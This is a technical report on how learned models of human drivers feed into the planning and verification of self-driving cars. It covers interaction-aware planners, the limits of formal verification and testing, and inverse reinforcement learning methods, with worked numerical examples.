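# Learned models of human behaviour and the verification of autonomous systems that depend on them

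## What a human model does inside an autonomous system

A robot that shares space with people has to act on some prediction of what they will do next. In many research systems, especially self-driving cars, that prediction comes from a human model, a computable rule that gives a person's probable actions in a given situation. Engineers usually fit the rule to data, either recordings of how people behave or people's answers about which of two behaviours they prefer. The fit is never exact. This matters for verification, which means showing that a system meets a precise requirement under stated assumptions, because the human model is one of those assumptions.

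### One lane change

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling in the right-hand lane at 25 metres per second, the fastest its software allows. A woman is coming up in the left-hand lane at 30 metres per second. The car moves into her lane 10 metres ahead of her because its human model predicts that she will brake. If she immediately brakes at 2 metres per second squared, she matches the car's speed after two and a half seconds, having closed 6.25 metres of the gap and left 3.75. If she starts braking one second late, she has only 5 metres left and still needs 6.25, so she hits the car. With these invented numbers, the plan works only if she starts braking within three quarters of a second.

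The field has a standard vocabulary for this scene, and Sadigh's *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), a doctoral thesis from Berkeley, lays it out in full. The *state* is everything about the scene that matters for what happens next: here, the position, heading and speed of both vehicles. An *action* is what a driver or controller does at one moment, such as a steering angle and an acceleration. The next state depends on the current state and on both parties' actions:

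$$x^{t+1} = f(x^t, u_R^t, u_H^t)$$

where $x$ is the state, $u_R$ the robot's action and $u_H$ the human's. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions that results. Since she reacts to the car and the car reacts to her, the two form a *closed loop*, and nobody can judge the car's behaviour without some account of hers.

A *reward function* is a formula that scores behaviour. Sadigh's version for driving is a weighted sum of features: staying near the middle of the lane, keeping off the road's edges, pointing along the road, driving near the speed limit and keeping clear of other vehicles. The robot has one such function, and the human model is another, which the planner assumes the driver is trying to maximise. A *specification* is a precise statement of what the system must always or almost always do, for instance "the gap never falls below two metres". A plan can earn a high reward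 and still violate the specification if the reward for speed outweighs the penalty for closeness.

The car plans at this level of detail only over a short horizon. It computes the best sequence of actions, carries out the first one, observes the new state and plans again. Control engineers call this model predictive control. It keeps the computation manageable and suits sensors with limited range.

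### The interaction-aware planner

An interaction-aware planner predicts how people will respond to the robot's own actions and takes advantage of the response. Sadigh writes it as two optimisations, one inside the other. For any plan $u_R$ that the robot might follow from the starting state $x^0$, the human's predicted response is whatever scores best on her reward function $R_H$:

$$u_H^*(x^0, u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x^0, u_R, u_H)$$

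The robot then picks the plan that scores best on its own reward function $R_R$, given that response:

$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x^0, u_R, u_H^*(x^0, u_R)\big)$$

In the lane change, the planner evaluates moving across immediately. It computes that the human driver's best response is to brake, and that the car would then reach the left lane sooner than if it waited.

This model simplifies a game between the two drivers, in which each tries to influence the other and neither can see the other's reward function. Sadigh gives three reasons for not solving that game: the computation is prohibitive, the game may have several equilibria with no way to tell which one applies, and people do not solve such games in everyday tasks. The planner therefore treats the robot as a leader and the human as a follower, who takes the robot's plan as given and chooses her best response. This requires the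 human to foresee the plan, and Sadigh argues that she can extrapolate it over a short enough horizon. Sadigh concedes that the model would fail in adversarial situations.

The way the planner finds its answer explains why errors in the human model matter so much. It improves a candidate plan step by step, following the gradient of the robot's reward:

$$\frac{dR_R}{du_R} = \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_R} + \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_H}\,\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R}$$

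The first term on the right is what the robot gains by moving differently if the human does nothing new. The second is what it gains by changing her behaviour. To get the last factor, Sadigh uses the fact that at the human's optimum the slope of $R_H$ with respect to her own actions is zero. Differentiating that condition gives

$$\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H^2}\right]^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H\,\partial u_R}$$

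So the planner relies on the fitted reward to predict both what she will do and how strongly she will react. Because it searches for plans with favourable predicted reactions, it will tend to steer towards situations where the model is too optimistic, even if the model is right on average.

*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) introduced the planner with demonstrations that became a reference point for later work. The car merged in front of a driver to slow her down, blocked two lanes to make a driver move into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that the other driver would go first. The optimisation produced the backing-up manoeuvre without anyone programming it, because the human model implied that a driver with more room would proceed.

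Sadigh's thesis reports the accompanying test on real people. Ten licensed drivers used a steering wheel and pedals in a simulator that showed the road from above. In one condition, the robot's reward was only for driving well. In the other, it included an extra term for the desired effect on the human, such as a penalty on the square of her speed. The effects appeared in all three scenarios. Drivers went more slowly when the robot planned to slow them, moved to the side it was steering them towards, and crossed the intersection first far more often when it planned for that. Their trajectories moved in the intended direction but fell short of those of a simulated driver who followed the model perfectly.

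This is good evidence that a rough model is enough to influence people, but weak evidence about safety. The human model came from one driver's demonstrations, the statistics come from repeated runs by ten people, and the test measured whether the robot could produce an effect, not how often the effect fails to appear. Sadigh lists the simple simulator, the short horizon and the restriction to one human driver among the limits of the work.

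### What the model buys and what it risks

Autonomous systems depend on models like this because the cautious alternative can leave a robot unable to move. In the lane change, if the car can't predict that the other driver will brake and must be safe whatever she does, it has to allow for her never braking. At a closing speed of 5 metres per second, she would eventually close any gap, so the car must wait for her to pass, and then for each driver after her. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, writes that in practice, cars that treat people as obstacles to avoid may never get to merge on a highway, or may get stuck at four-way stops. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, agree that the approach is physically safe but object that it makes cars defensive and hard for others to read.

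Most designs assume something between "she can do anything" and "she will do what the model predicts". In the example, if the designer assumes only that she starts braking within $d$ seconds, at the same 2 metres per second squared, the car needs a gap of more than $6.25 + 5d$ metres. Allowing 1.5 seconds for her to react raises the minimum to 13.75 metres. Each further second adds 5 metres, and dense traffic may not leave that much room. Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2020) describe the same tension as a key challenge, because a planner has to account for uncertainty in what human drivers will do without losing too much performance. They use a separate safety controller that interferes as little as possible with the planner's intended path.

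Replanning also offers some protection. Dragan reports an online experiment in which 234 people solved route-planning puzzles together with a robot. The robot wrongly modelled each person as a perfect collaborator who would follow the jointly optimal plan. When the robot recomputed that plan after each of the person's moves, the team finished significantly faster than when it stuck to its original plan. A wrong model can work well enough if the robot can correct its plan. In the lane change, however, the correction may come too late, because once the car is 10 metres ahead of a driver who is looking at her phone, it has only bad options left.

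Sadigh notes that some drivers are more aggressive than her planner's model assumes and would not brake when the car merges in front of them, and that the same driver may behave differently when distracted. Her later planner therefore estimates the driver's type during the encounter, sometimes by nudging towards the other lane and watching the reaction. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (Sadigh, 2020) shows the car abandoning the merge when the other driver seems distracted. Estimating the type helps only if the driver resembles one of the types the planner considers.

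### Predictor, simulated person, standard of competence

The human model described so far is a predictor inside the planner. Developers of autonomous systems also use human models in two other ways, and it is easy to lose track of which use a given model is meant for.

In testing, a model can simulate a person. Engineers put the robot in a simulated world, and the model drives the other car. A good model for this purpose covers the range of real behaviour, including the rare driver who is not watching the road, because tests that left such drivers out would be misleading. A predictor, however, would be useless if it predicted such behaviour at every moment.

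A model can also serve as a standard for how a careful driver ought to act, which an assessor uses to judge whether a crash was avoidable. Regulators use such standards to assess automated vehicles. The standard need not describe how any real person drives. If it said that a competent driver reacts within three quarters of a second, the invented crash would count as her failure, but that would be no reason for the car to predict that she will react in time. A planner that uses the standard as its predictor will be overconfident around ordinary people.

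The most serious confusion arises when the same model both predicts a person's behaviour and simulates that person in tests. Suppose the planner predicts that a driver will brake immediately, and the simulated driver follows the same rule. In a thousand runs, she brakes immediately every time, and the gap always settles at 3.75 metres. The tests may catch bugs in the optimiser or mistakes in the vehicle dynamics, but they cannot catch an error in the human model, because they compare the model with itself and find no difference, whatever real drivers do. Adding random noise to the simulated driver helps only if the noise includes the behaviour that the model left out. Simulating the driver with a second model built from the same features may not help either, because both models would lack any feature left out of that set, such as where the driver is looking.

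Published evaluations have often been open to a version of this problem. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, point out that many studies test their controllers against simulated drivers whose underlying models have often not been validated on natural driving. The intelligent driver model, a standard formula for how one car follows another, was the predictor in some of the controllers they reviewed and the simulated driver in tests of others. They knew of no study that had checked it against natural driving data for either use.

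Tests can also replay recordings of real traffic instead of using a human model. The trajectories are realistic, but the recorded drivers cannot react to the robot, so the test is open-loop. Volunteers in a simple simulator can react, but without the motion cues or sense of risk they would have on a road. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, found that tests with real people were becoming more common, but most aimed to show that a controller could run in real time, and few examined the interaction itself. They argue that tests against a driver model yield only proxy measures of how the controller would perform with people.

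### What people do and what people want

In the nested formula, $R_H$ is used to predict what the other driver will do, while $R_R$ specifies what the robot should do. The robot's designers want $R_R$ to reflect what people want from it. Dragan treats inferring what people want as a separate problem. Designers can easily write the wrong reward, so she argues that the robot should treat the written reward as evidence about what the person wants and remain uncertain about the rest.

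Both kinds of model can take the same mathematical form, and researchers can fit both to human data, which is probably why people confuse them. Sadigh's 2020 overview lists both demonstrations and preferences as ways of learning the human driver's reward. But someone who tailgates every morning may well want a self-driving car to keep its distance. Her driving is the right evidence for predicting her, while a car that will carry her should be designed from her stated preference. An error in $R_H$ makes the car mispredict another driver, whereas a car with the wrong $R_R$ may predict everything correctly and still pursue the wrong goal.

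### Four ways of checking

Formal verification starts from a model of the system, a model of its environment and a specification, which *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) labels $S$, $E$ and $\Phi$. It checks whether $S$, running in $E$, satisfies $\Phi$. If it does, verification may produce a proof. If it doesn't, verification usually produces a counterexample, which is a specific run that violates $\Phi$. In the lane change, the other driver is part of $E$, so a proof that the gap never falls below two metres covers every behaviour that $E$ allows her, but no others.

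Testing runs the system in chosen or sampled situations and checks each outcome. It can reveal failures and, if the samples are well chosen, help estimate how often they occur. Falsification uses an algorithm to search for behaviour that violates the specification. For example, it might let the simulated driver depart slightly from the fitted model and look for a departure that causes a crash. Finding one gives the designers a definite counterexample, but a search that finds none does not prove that the system meets the specification, because it may have missed a violation. Runtime monitoring checks behaviour while the system operates. In the lane change, a monitor would check whether the driver has begun to brake and trigger a fallback if she has not. This helps only if the alarm leaves enough time and room to act.

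Usage varies, so it helps to check which of these an author means. Seshia and his co-authors apply "formal verification" to any technique that uses some aspect of formal methods, including simulation that searches for violations of a formal specification without a guarantee of finding them. This report uses the narrower sense.

### Human behaviour as an obstacle to modelling the environment

Of the three inputs, the environment model $E$ causes the most trouble here. Seshia and his co-authors put environment modelling first among their five challenges for verified AI. In the classic successes of formal methods, such as checking a device driver, the environment interacts with the system only through a well-defined interface, so an engineer can let the modelled environment do anything the interface permits. This over-approximates reality by including behaviours that would never occur, but it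 is sound, because a system that is correct against every permitted behaviour is also correct against the real ones.

The same approach fails in traffic, for the same reason the cautious car never merged. An environment model that includes every conceivable driver includes some who will hit the car whatever it does, and the verifier reports each of these collisions as a bug. The latest version of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* divides the problem into three parts. Designers may be unable to list all the variables that matter on a street. They have to find a level of detail that avoids too many spurious bug reports. They also have to model human behaviour, which varies between people and is uncertain even for one person.

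Learning the human model from data is the obvious response to uncertainty about human behaviour, but the paper warns that this introduces uncertainty of another kind. The 2017 version gives the example of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from recorded behaviour. The accuracy of the result depends on the features that the designer chose by hand and on the amount and quality of the data. The paper calls for guarantees on how accurate such predictions are, and for uncertainty in the learned parameters to be a "first-class entity" in the model, so that a verifier has to account for it. A proof that uses only the single best-fitting driver model does not meet that requirement.

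They proposed that designers work out which assumptions about the environment are sufficient for the specification to hold, and choose ones the system can check as it runs, rather than try to describe the environment completely. For the lane change, one such assumption is "she begins to brake within three quarters of a second". It is much weaker than a full model of her driving, and a sensor can test it. They reported that extracting such assumptions had worked in simple cases but needed more research to become practical. Four years later, Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues (2021) still listed human adaptation and variability among the particular challenges that human-robot interaction poses for formal methods.

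## Fitting a model from demonstrations

An engineer would normally build the driver model in the lane change by applying inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to recordings of traffic, called demonstrations. This saves writing the reward function by hand (Arora and Doshi, 2018).

The engineer first chooses the recordings and the features to weight in the reward, then writes a formula for how probable the recordings would be under any given weights. The engineer adjusts the weights to maximise that probability and uses the fitted model to predict human behaviour. Each step involves choices, which become assumptions of any proof or test that later relies on the model.

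### Choosing the data and the features

*Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2020) applies the whole procedure to a public dataset. The dataset gives the positions of nearly 3,000 vehicles, ten times a second, on 640 metres of US Highway 101 during fifteen minutes of one morning. The positions were so noisy that the researchers had to smooth them before computing accelerations.

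Each driver spent 50 to 70 seconds on the stretch. Huang and colleagues divided each driver's data into 50 five-second pieces, fitted the model to 35 of them and tested it on the other 15. The pieces must overlap, because together they add up to 250 seconds. Since the split was random, a test piece will usually share most of its seconds with pieces used for fitting, which makes this an easier test than using data from the same driver on another day.

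Their features cover what a highway driver plausibly cares about. One is speed. Three measure comfort: forward acceleration, sideways acceleration and jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. Two measure risk, and grow as the time gap to the vehicle in front or behind shrinks. One marks a collision, and the last adds up the braking that the driver's move would force on others. They summed each feature along the trajectory and divided it by its largest value in the dataset, so that metres per second and collisions ended up on comparable scales. If $f(\xi)$ is the resulting list of numbers for a trajectory $\xi$, and $\theta$ is a list of weights, the reward is

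$$R(\xi) = \theta^\top f(\xi)$$

None of these eight features describes where the driver is looking, so no choice of weights will produce a driver who brakes late because she is looking at her phone.

### The likelihood and its gradient

Real drivers don't maximise any formula exactly, so the model has to allow for imperfect choices. The usual device is the noisily rational model, also called the Boltzmann model, in which a person chooses better-scoring trajectories exponentially more often:

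$$P(\xi \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\theta^\top f(\xi)}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\xi'} e^{\beta\,\theta^\top f(\xi')}$$

The partition function $Z$ sums over every trajectory the person could have taken and makes the probabilities add up to one. The rationality coefficient $\beta$ sets how reliably she picks the best-scoring trajectory. She picks at random when $\beta$ is zero and almost always picks the best when it is large. Because $\beta$ only appears multiplied by $\theta$, doubling one and halving the other leaves the probabilities unchanged, so engineers often fix $\beta$ in advance. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, set $\beta$ to 1, and the formulas below do the same.

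For $N$ demonstrations with the same alternatives available each time, the log-likelihood is

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \theta^\top f(\xi_i) - N \log Z(\theta)$$

The first part is easy to differentiate. For the second,

$$\nabla \log Z(\theta) = \frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\sum_{\xi'} f(\xi')\,e^{\theta^\top f(\xi')} = \sum_{\xi'} P(\xi' \mid \theta)\, f(\xi')$$

which is the average value of the features that the model itself predicts. Therefore

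$$\nabla L(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\xi_i) - N\,\mathbb{E}_\theta[f]$$

The gradient is the observed feature total minus the expected total. If people in the recordings brake harder than the model predicts, the weight on braking goes up. Fitting stops when the two totals agree. In real data, demonstrations start from different situations, so each has its own $Z$ and its own expected features, but the rule is the same.

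Suppose a driver meets a merging car 10 times, yields 7 times and goes 3 times. Let the only feature be 1 for going and 0 for yielding. Then

$$P(\text{go}) = \frac{e^{\theta}}{1+e^{\theta}}$$

At $\theta = 0$ the model's expected number of goes is 5 and the data contain 3, so the gradient is $3 - 5 = -2$ and the weight should fall. The gradient reaches zero when $10\,P(\text{go}) = 3$, which gives $\theta = \ln(3/7) \approx -0.85$. The fitted model then predicts that she will go in 30% of future encounters, whether the gap is 5 metres or 50, because it has no feature for the gap.

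Events that never occur in the data cause a problem for this calculation. If she had yielded all 10 times, the gradient would be $0 - 10\,P(\text{go})$, which is negative however low the weight already is. The weight would fall without limit, and the model would predict from ten encounters that she never goes. Engineers prevent this with regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Collisions cause the same problem, since recorded drivers hardly ever crash. Huang and colleagues penalised the squares of the weights. They also set the collision weight, the one that matters most for safety, to $-10$ by hand instead of fitting it to the traffic data, because this gave more accurate predictions.

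### Where the exponential form comes from

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the problem for a Markov decision process, a model made up of states, actions, the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another, and a reward. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. They first assumed that the person's whole policy is known and characterised every reward function that would make it optimal. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, writes out the condition. If the policy $\pi$ chooses action $a_1$ in state $s$, then

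$$\sum_{s'} P_{sa_1}(s')\,V^{\pi}(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P_{sa}(s')\,V^{\pi}(s') \quad \text{for all } s, a$$

where $V^{\pi}(s')$ is the total reward she can expect from state $s'$ onwards. Her action must lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as any alternative would. A reward of zero everywhere passes this test, because then nothing she does makes any difference. Ng and Russell therefore added a tie-breaker: they preferred the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. They also gave a version for the realistic case, in which the engineer has only a finite number of recorded trajectories.

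Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to do without the right reward. They worked with feature expectations, written $\mu$, which are the average feature totals that a policy produces, with later moments counting for less. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's value is $w^\top \mu$. Two policies with nearly equal feature expectations must then have nearly equal value, whatever the true weights are:

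$$|w^\top \mu(\tilde\pi) - w^\top \mu_E| \;\le\; \|w\|_2\,\|\mu(\tilde\pi) - \mu_E\|_2 \;\le\; \epsilon$$

Here $\mu_E$ is the expert's feature expectations, $\tilde\pi$ is the learned policy, the weights have length at most one, and $\epsilon$ is the remaining gap between the two sets of expectations. The algorithm finds the weights under which the expert most clearly outperforms every policy found so far, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. It repeats this until no weights give the expert a lead above $\epsilon$. They also proved how many demonstrations are enough. With six features, a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible total reward, and 95% confidence, their formula gives about 6,600. This is a worst-case figure, and practical datasets are often far smaller.

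This guarantee is more useful for a robot that should drive as well as the expert than for a planner that has to predict what the expert will do. Two drivers can have the same average speed and average distance to other cars even if only one of them brakes when the robot cuts in.

Abbeel and Ng's condition also leaves open which behaviour to predict, since many different mixtures of trajectories have the same average features. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settled this by choosing the distribution with the highest entropy, meaning the one that adds no preference beyond what the averages require. They maximise $-\sum_\xi P(\xi)\log P(\xi)$ subject to $\sum_\xi P(\xi) f(\xi) = \tilde f$, where $\tilde f$ is the observed average, and to the probabilities summing to one. Attaching a multiplier $\theta$ to the first constraint and $\lambda$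 to the second, and setting the derivative with respect to each $P(\xi)$ to zero, gives

$$-\log P(\xi) - 1 + \theta^\top f(\xi) + \lambda = 0$$

so $P(\xi)$ is proportional to $e^{\theta^\top f(\xi)}$. This is the noisily rational model again, and the reward weights are the multipliers. For a deterministic Markov decision process the problem is convex, so an optimiser can't get stuck at a second-best set of weights.

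"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tests its method on taxi routes around Pittsburgh. The data covered 25 drivers, 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles, on a network of over 300,000 road segments. There were too many possible routes to list, so the algorithm works backwards from the destination to get the probability of each turn, then forwards from the start to get the expected number of visits to each segment. The model used 22 features, such as miles of each road type and numbers of left turns. On trips held back from fitting, its most likely route matched 79% of the distance drivers covered, compared with 72% for a model that always picks the fastest route. It matched at least 90% of the real route on 53% of trips, compared with 43% for the fastest-route model.

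The improvement is modest, and the setting is easier to model than the lane change. On a road map, drivers choose from a finite set of turns, and each turn reliably leads to the next street. For actions with random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues had to assume that the randomness has little effect on behaviour. That assumption is harder to accept in dense traffic, where the outcome of a manoeuvre depends on what other drivers do.

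### Continuous driving: the local quadratic method

Steering and acceleration can take any value within a range. A five-second trajectory in steps of a tenth of a second contains 50 steering values and 50 accelerations, so $Z$ becomes an integral over 100 dimensions. Even if each value were limited to ten settings, there would be $10^{100}$ trajectories to sum over.

Levine and Koltun published a way round this in 2012, which Wu and colleagues used as one of their baselines. It replaces the reward near each demonstration with a quadratic, which turns $Z$ into a Gaussian integral with a known answer. Let $u$ be the demonstrated sequence of actions and $\delta$ a small change to it. Let $g$ be the slope of the reward at $u$, and $H$ its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the reward curves. Then

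$$R(u+\delta) \approx R(u) + g^\top\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

Putting this into $Z$ and integrating over $\delta$ gives, for $d$ dimensions,

$$\log P(u \mid \theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,g^\top H^{-1} g + \tfrac{1}{2}\log|{-H}| - \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi$$

Near a peak the reward curves downwards in every direction, so the first term is never positive. It is zero when the slope is zero, and more negative the further the demonstration lies from the top. On its own, this term would favour a reward of zero, which has no slope anywhere. The Hessian term prevents this by falling towards minus infinity as the reward flattens. The weights that fit best therefore put the driver near the top of a reasonably sharp peak.

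A one-dimensional example illustrates the two terms. Suppose the reward for braking at $a$ metres per second squared is $-\theta(a-2)^2$, and the only recording shows a driver braking at 1.5. At 1.5, the reward has slope $\theta$ and second derivative $-2\theta$. Apart from a constant, the log-likelihood is $-\theta/4 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\theta)$, which peaks at $\theta = 2$. The fitted model is a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, which equals the driver's distance from the optimum.

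The method compares what the person did only with small variations on it. When a driver yields, it compares her trajectory with slightly firmer and slightly gentler braking, but not with going first, which is separated from yielding by a range of near-collisions. The fit therefore ignores the choice between yielding and going first, which matters most to the robot. The approximation also fails if the reward curves upwards at the demonstration, because the integral then has no finite value. Wu and colleagues found that the method was sensitive to noise and to the choice of features, and that computing the Hessian caused numerical problems.

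### Fitting with sampled trajectories

The alternative is to generate a limited set of plausible trajectories for each situation and use them to approximate the full set. $Z$ becomes an ordinary sum, and the gradient is still the observed features minus the expected features. Huang and colleagues let the driver aim for any of eleven speeds, from 5 metres per second slower than her current speed to 5 faster, in her own lane or a neighbouring one. This gave at most 33 candidates, each a smooth polynomial curve from her current state to a target. They simulated each candidate, with the vehicles behind braking according to the intelligent driver model if she came too close. Fitting one driver took about 18 minutes on a desktop processor.

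To predict what a driver will do in a new situation, the program again generates candidates, scores them with the fitted weights and converts the scores into probabilities. In one example, the model gave a probability of nearly 75% to overtaking on the right, which is what the driver did. Huang and colleagues measured the distance between the driver's real position after five seconds and the closest of the three most probable predictions. The average was 2.07 metres with a separate reward for each driver, against 4.50 metres for a pair of standard hand-written rules for following and lane changing. This comparison favours the model, because it was judged on the best of three predictions and the rules made only one.

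The fitted weights depend on which candidates the generator produces. In the yield-or-go example, suppose it produces two nearly identical ways of yielding and one way of going. Then $P(\text{go}) = e^\theta/(e^\theta + 2)$, and matching the observed 30% requires $\theta = \ln(6/7)$, about $-0.15$ instead of $-0.85$, although the driver and the data are the same. If the planner later uses this weight with one candidate of each kind, it will predict that she goes 46% of the time.

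Wu and colleagues corrected for this by resampling the candidates so that they spread evenly over the space of features. Their generator also produces trajectories for both yielding and passing, which addresses the limitation of the quadratic method. In recordings from American roundabouts, their predicted trajectories for 83 held-out encounters between two vehicles were on average 0.07 metres from the real ones, compared with 0.14 for the quadratic method. Fitting took five minutes instead of ninety. They also reported a higher likelihood for the real trajectories, but they computed every method's likelihood over candidates from their own generator, which may favour their method.

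Wu and colleagues kept only the generator's collision-free paths, on the grounds that human drivers also try to avoid crashing. This makes fitting more efficient. But predictions drawn from the same generator will leave out the driver who fails to notice the robot, whatever the fitted weights, and that omission matters for verification.

Huang and colleagues showed how easily candidates can mislead. In one variant, surrounding vehicles kept to their recorded paths and did not react to the simulated driver, so some ordinary lane changes looked like crashes. The model's average error was slightly lower on the training data than when vehicles reacted (1.53 metres against 1.57) but higher on the test pieces (2.15 against 2.07). Choosing by training fit alone would therefore have led to the worse simulation. For a single reward shared by all drivers, the test error rose from 2.68 to 3.17 metres.

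### A distribution over rewards

Everything so far returns one set of weights. Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, returns a probability for every possible set. It starts from a prior $P(\theta)$, which records what the engineer believes before seeing any data, and updates it:

$$P(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto P(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations. There is rarely a formula for the result, so programs usually draw a large number of weight vectors from it.

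The yield-or-go example is simple enough to solve exactly. If every probability of going is equally likely beforehand, then after 3 goes in 10 encounters there is a 95% chance that the true probability lies between about 11% and 61%. With 30 goes in 100, the range shrinks to roughly 22% to 40%. The maximum-likelihood weight is $-0.85$ in both cases, so it doesn't reflect this difference in uncertainty. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry wanted verifiers to take uncertainty in learned parameters into account, and a posterior distribution like this is one way to supply it. However, the range depends on the model being right and doesn't allow for a missing feature. Some differences between rewards also never affect behaviour, so more data can't reveal them.

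Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood also differs from the one above because it scores each action by the best total reward obtainable afterwards, $P(a \mid s, \theta) \propto e^{Q^*(s,a)}$, instead of scoring whole trajectories. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, two of which share their first turn. Scoring whole routes gives each a probability of one third. Scoring one action at a time gives one half to the route with its own first turn and one quarter to each of the others, so the prediction depends on where the road forks. On the taxi data, the action-by-action model matched 77% of the distance, compared with 79% for the trajectory model.

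### Different kinds of drivers

A single reward describes an average driver, who may not resemble any real one. Suppose the 30% in the example is an average over two invented types of driver. Two thirds are cautious and go 10% of the time, and the rest are assertive and go 70% of the time. If the robot has seen a driver go once, the probability that she is assertive rises from 33% to 78%. The predicted chance that she goes next time rises from 30% to 57%, while the averaged model would still predict 30%.

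In *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020) built a system along these lines that computes the features of each recorded trajectory, groups trajectories with similar features, and fits one reward to each group by the quadratic method. On the road, it finds the group that best fits a driver's recent behaviour and predicts what the driver will do by optimising that group's reward. It repeats this at every step, so it can follow a driver whose style changes. A second version fits a reward to each demonstration and averages the rewards of the demonstrations most similar to the current driver's behaviour.

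On 60 held-out roundabout trajectories, the average error was 9.9 metres with one shared reward, 8.7 with three groups and 6.5 with the similarity method. The last figure is somewhat optimistic because it is the best result from several settings for the number of similar demonstrations; the best setting was 19. A single nearest neighbour had worked best on synthetic data without measurement noise, but real recordings are noisy and sparse, so a reward fitted to only one of them is unreliable.

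Grouping demonstrations first and then fitting a reward to each group assumes that people who drive similarly want similar things. A cautious driver in a hurry and an assertive driver stuck behind a lorry could easily end up in the same group. Sun and colleagues discuss earlier methods that instead alternate between assigning each demonstration to a reward and refitting the rewards, but they consider these methods too hard to scale to continuous driving.

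Huang and colleagues instead fitted a separate reward for each driver. On their test pieces, the average error was 2.07 metres, compared with 2.68 for one reward shared by all drivers, although the pieces overlap, which favours the individual rewards. The individual rewards also depended more on knowing what the surrounding traffic would do. When a forecast replaced the recorded motion of other vehicles, their error rose to 2.32 metres, while that of the shared reward barely changed. A robot that meets a stranger has only a few seconds of her driving to learn from, so individual rewards make more sense for a car learning its owner's style.

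### Models that go straight to actions

An engineer can also skip the reward and fit a model directly to what people do in each situation. Sun and colleagues call this a policy representation, as opposed to a representation of people's incentives. The simplest form is behaviour cloning, which treats each recorded moment as a training example, with the situation as input and the driver's action as the correct output. Trajectory forecasters take the recent motion of everyone in the scene and output likely paths for the next few seconds, usually several with a probability for each. The large sequence models that developers trained on driving logs in 2025 and 2026 work like language models. They break motion into short standard pieces and learn to predict the next piece for every vehicle. Running such a model step by step produces simulated traffic in which the vehicles react to one another.

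A neural network fitted to demonstrations is not limited to a hand-written list of features. If the data include a driver's head position and it affects her braking, the network can learn this even if nobody thought of it. However, the network needs more data than a model with built-in assumptions, such as that drivers want to arrive and dislike crashing.

Small errors also accumulate. A cloned driver model that drifts slightly from the lane centre reaches a position that careful human drivers rarely occupy, where training data are sparse and the next error is likely to be larger. A learned reward still provides guidance there, because staying near the lane centre scores well even from an unfamiliar position. Abbeel and Ng gave a similar reason for learning rewards, noting that following an expert's recorded path on a highway would fail because the traffic is different each time.

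Choudhury and colleagues compared structured and black-box models directly in 2019, including cases in which the structured model's assumptions about the person were wrong. The structured models needed much less data and were more robust when the situations changed, but the black-box models performed better with enough interaction data.

Wu and colleagues later compared their own model, which used four hand-chosen features, with several baselines, one of which learned both its reward and its policy as neural networks from raw trajectories. Trained on 80 recordings of drivers crossing a roundabout with little interaction, this baseline had an average error of 3.7 metres at the same roundabout and 46.7 metres on roads with a different layout. The errors of their own model were 0.2 and 0.7 metres. They suggested that 80 recordings were too few for a network, so the result is little evidence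 about sequence models trained on far more driving. It is more relevant to models of warehouse workers or hospital porters, for whom there may be no large archive of recordings.

More demonstrations of the same kind do not establish how people will respond to the robot. In recorded traffic, drivers often merge when the car behind is already slowing down. A model trained to continue such recordings may learn that merging and slowing go together, and predict that a driver in the left-hand lane will brake whenever the robot moves into that lane. The planner would then treat a correlation in the logs as an effect it can cause. A reward model can absorb the same error through its weights, but it must at least represent braking as worthwhile for the driver.

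Some driver models are trained without demonstrations. In *Driver Modeling through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavioral Game Theory*, Albaba and Yildiz (2020) wrote the reward by hand and trained simulated drivers in stages. The simplest driver follows a fixed rule. In each of three rounds of training, a new driver learns the best response to traffic made up of the previous kind. They proposed using these drivers as simulated traffic for testing autonomous vehicles, and used highway recordings to set the ranges of the simulation and to check the drivers afterwards. This approach needs less data, but the reward is the designers' guess at what motivates drivers.

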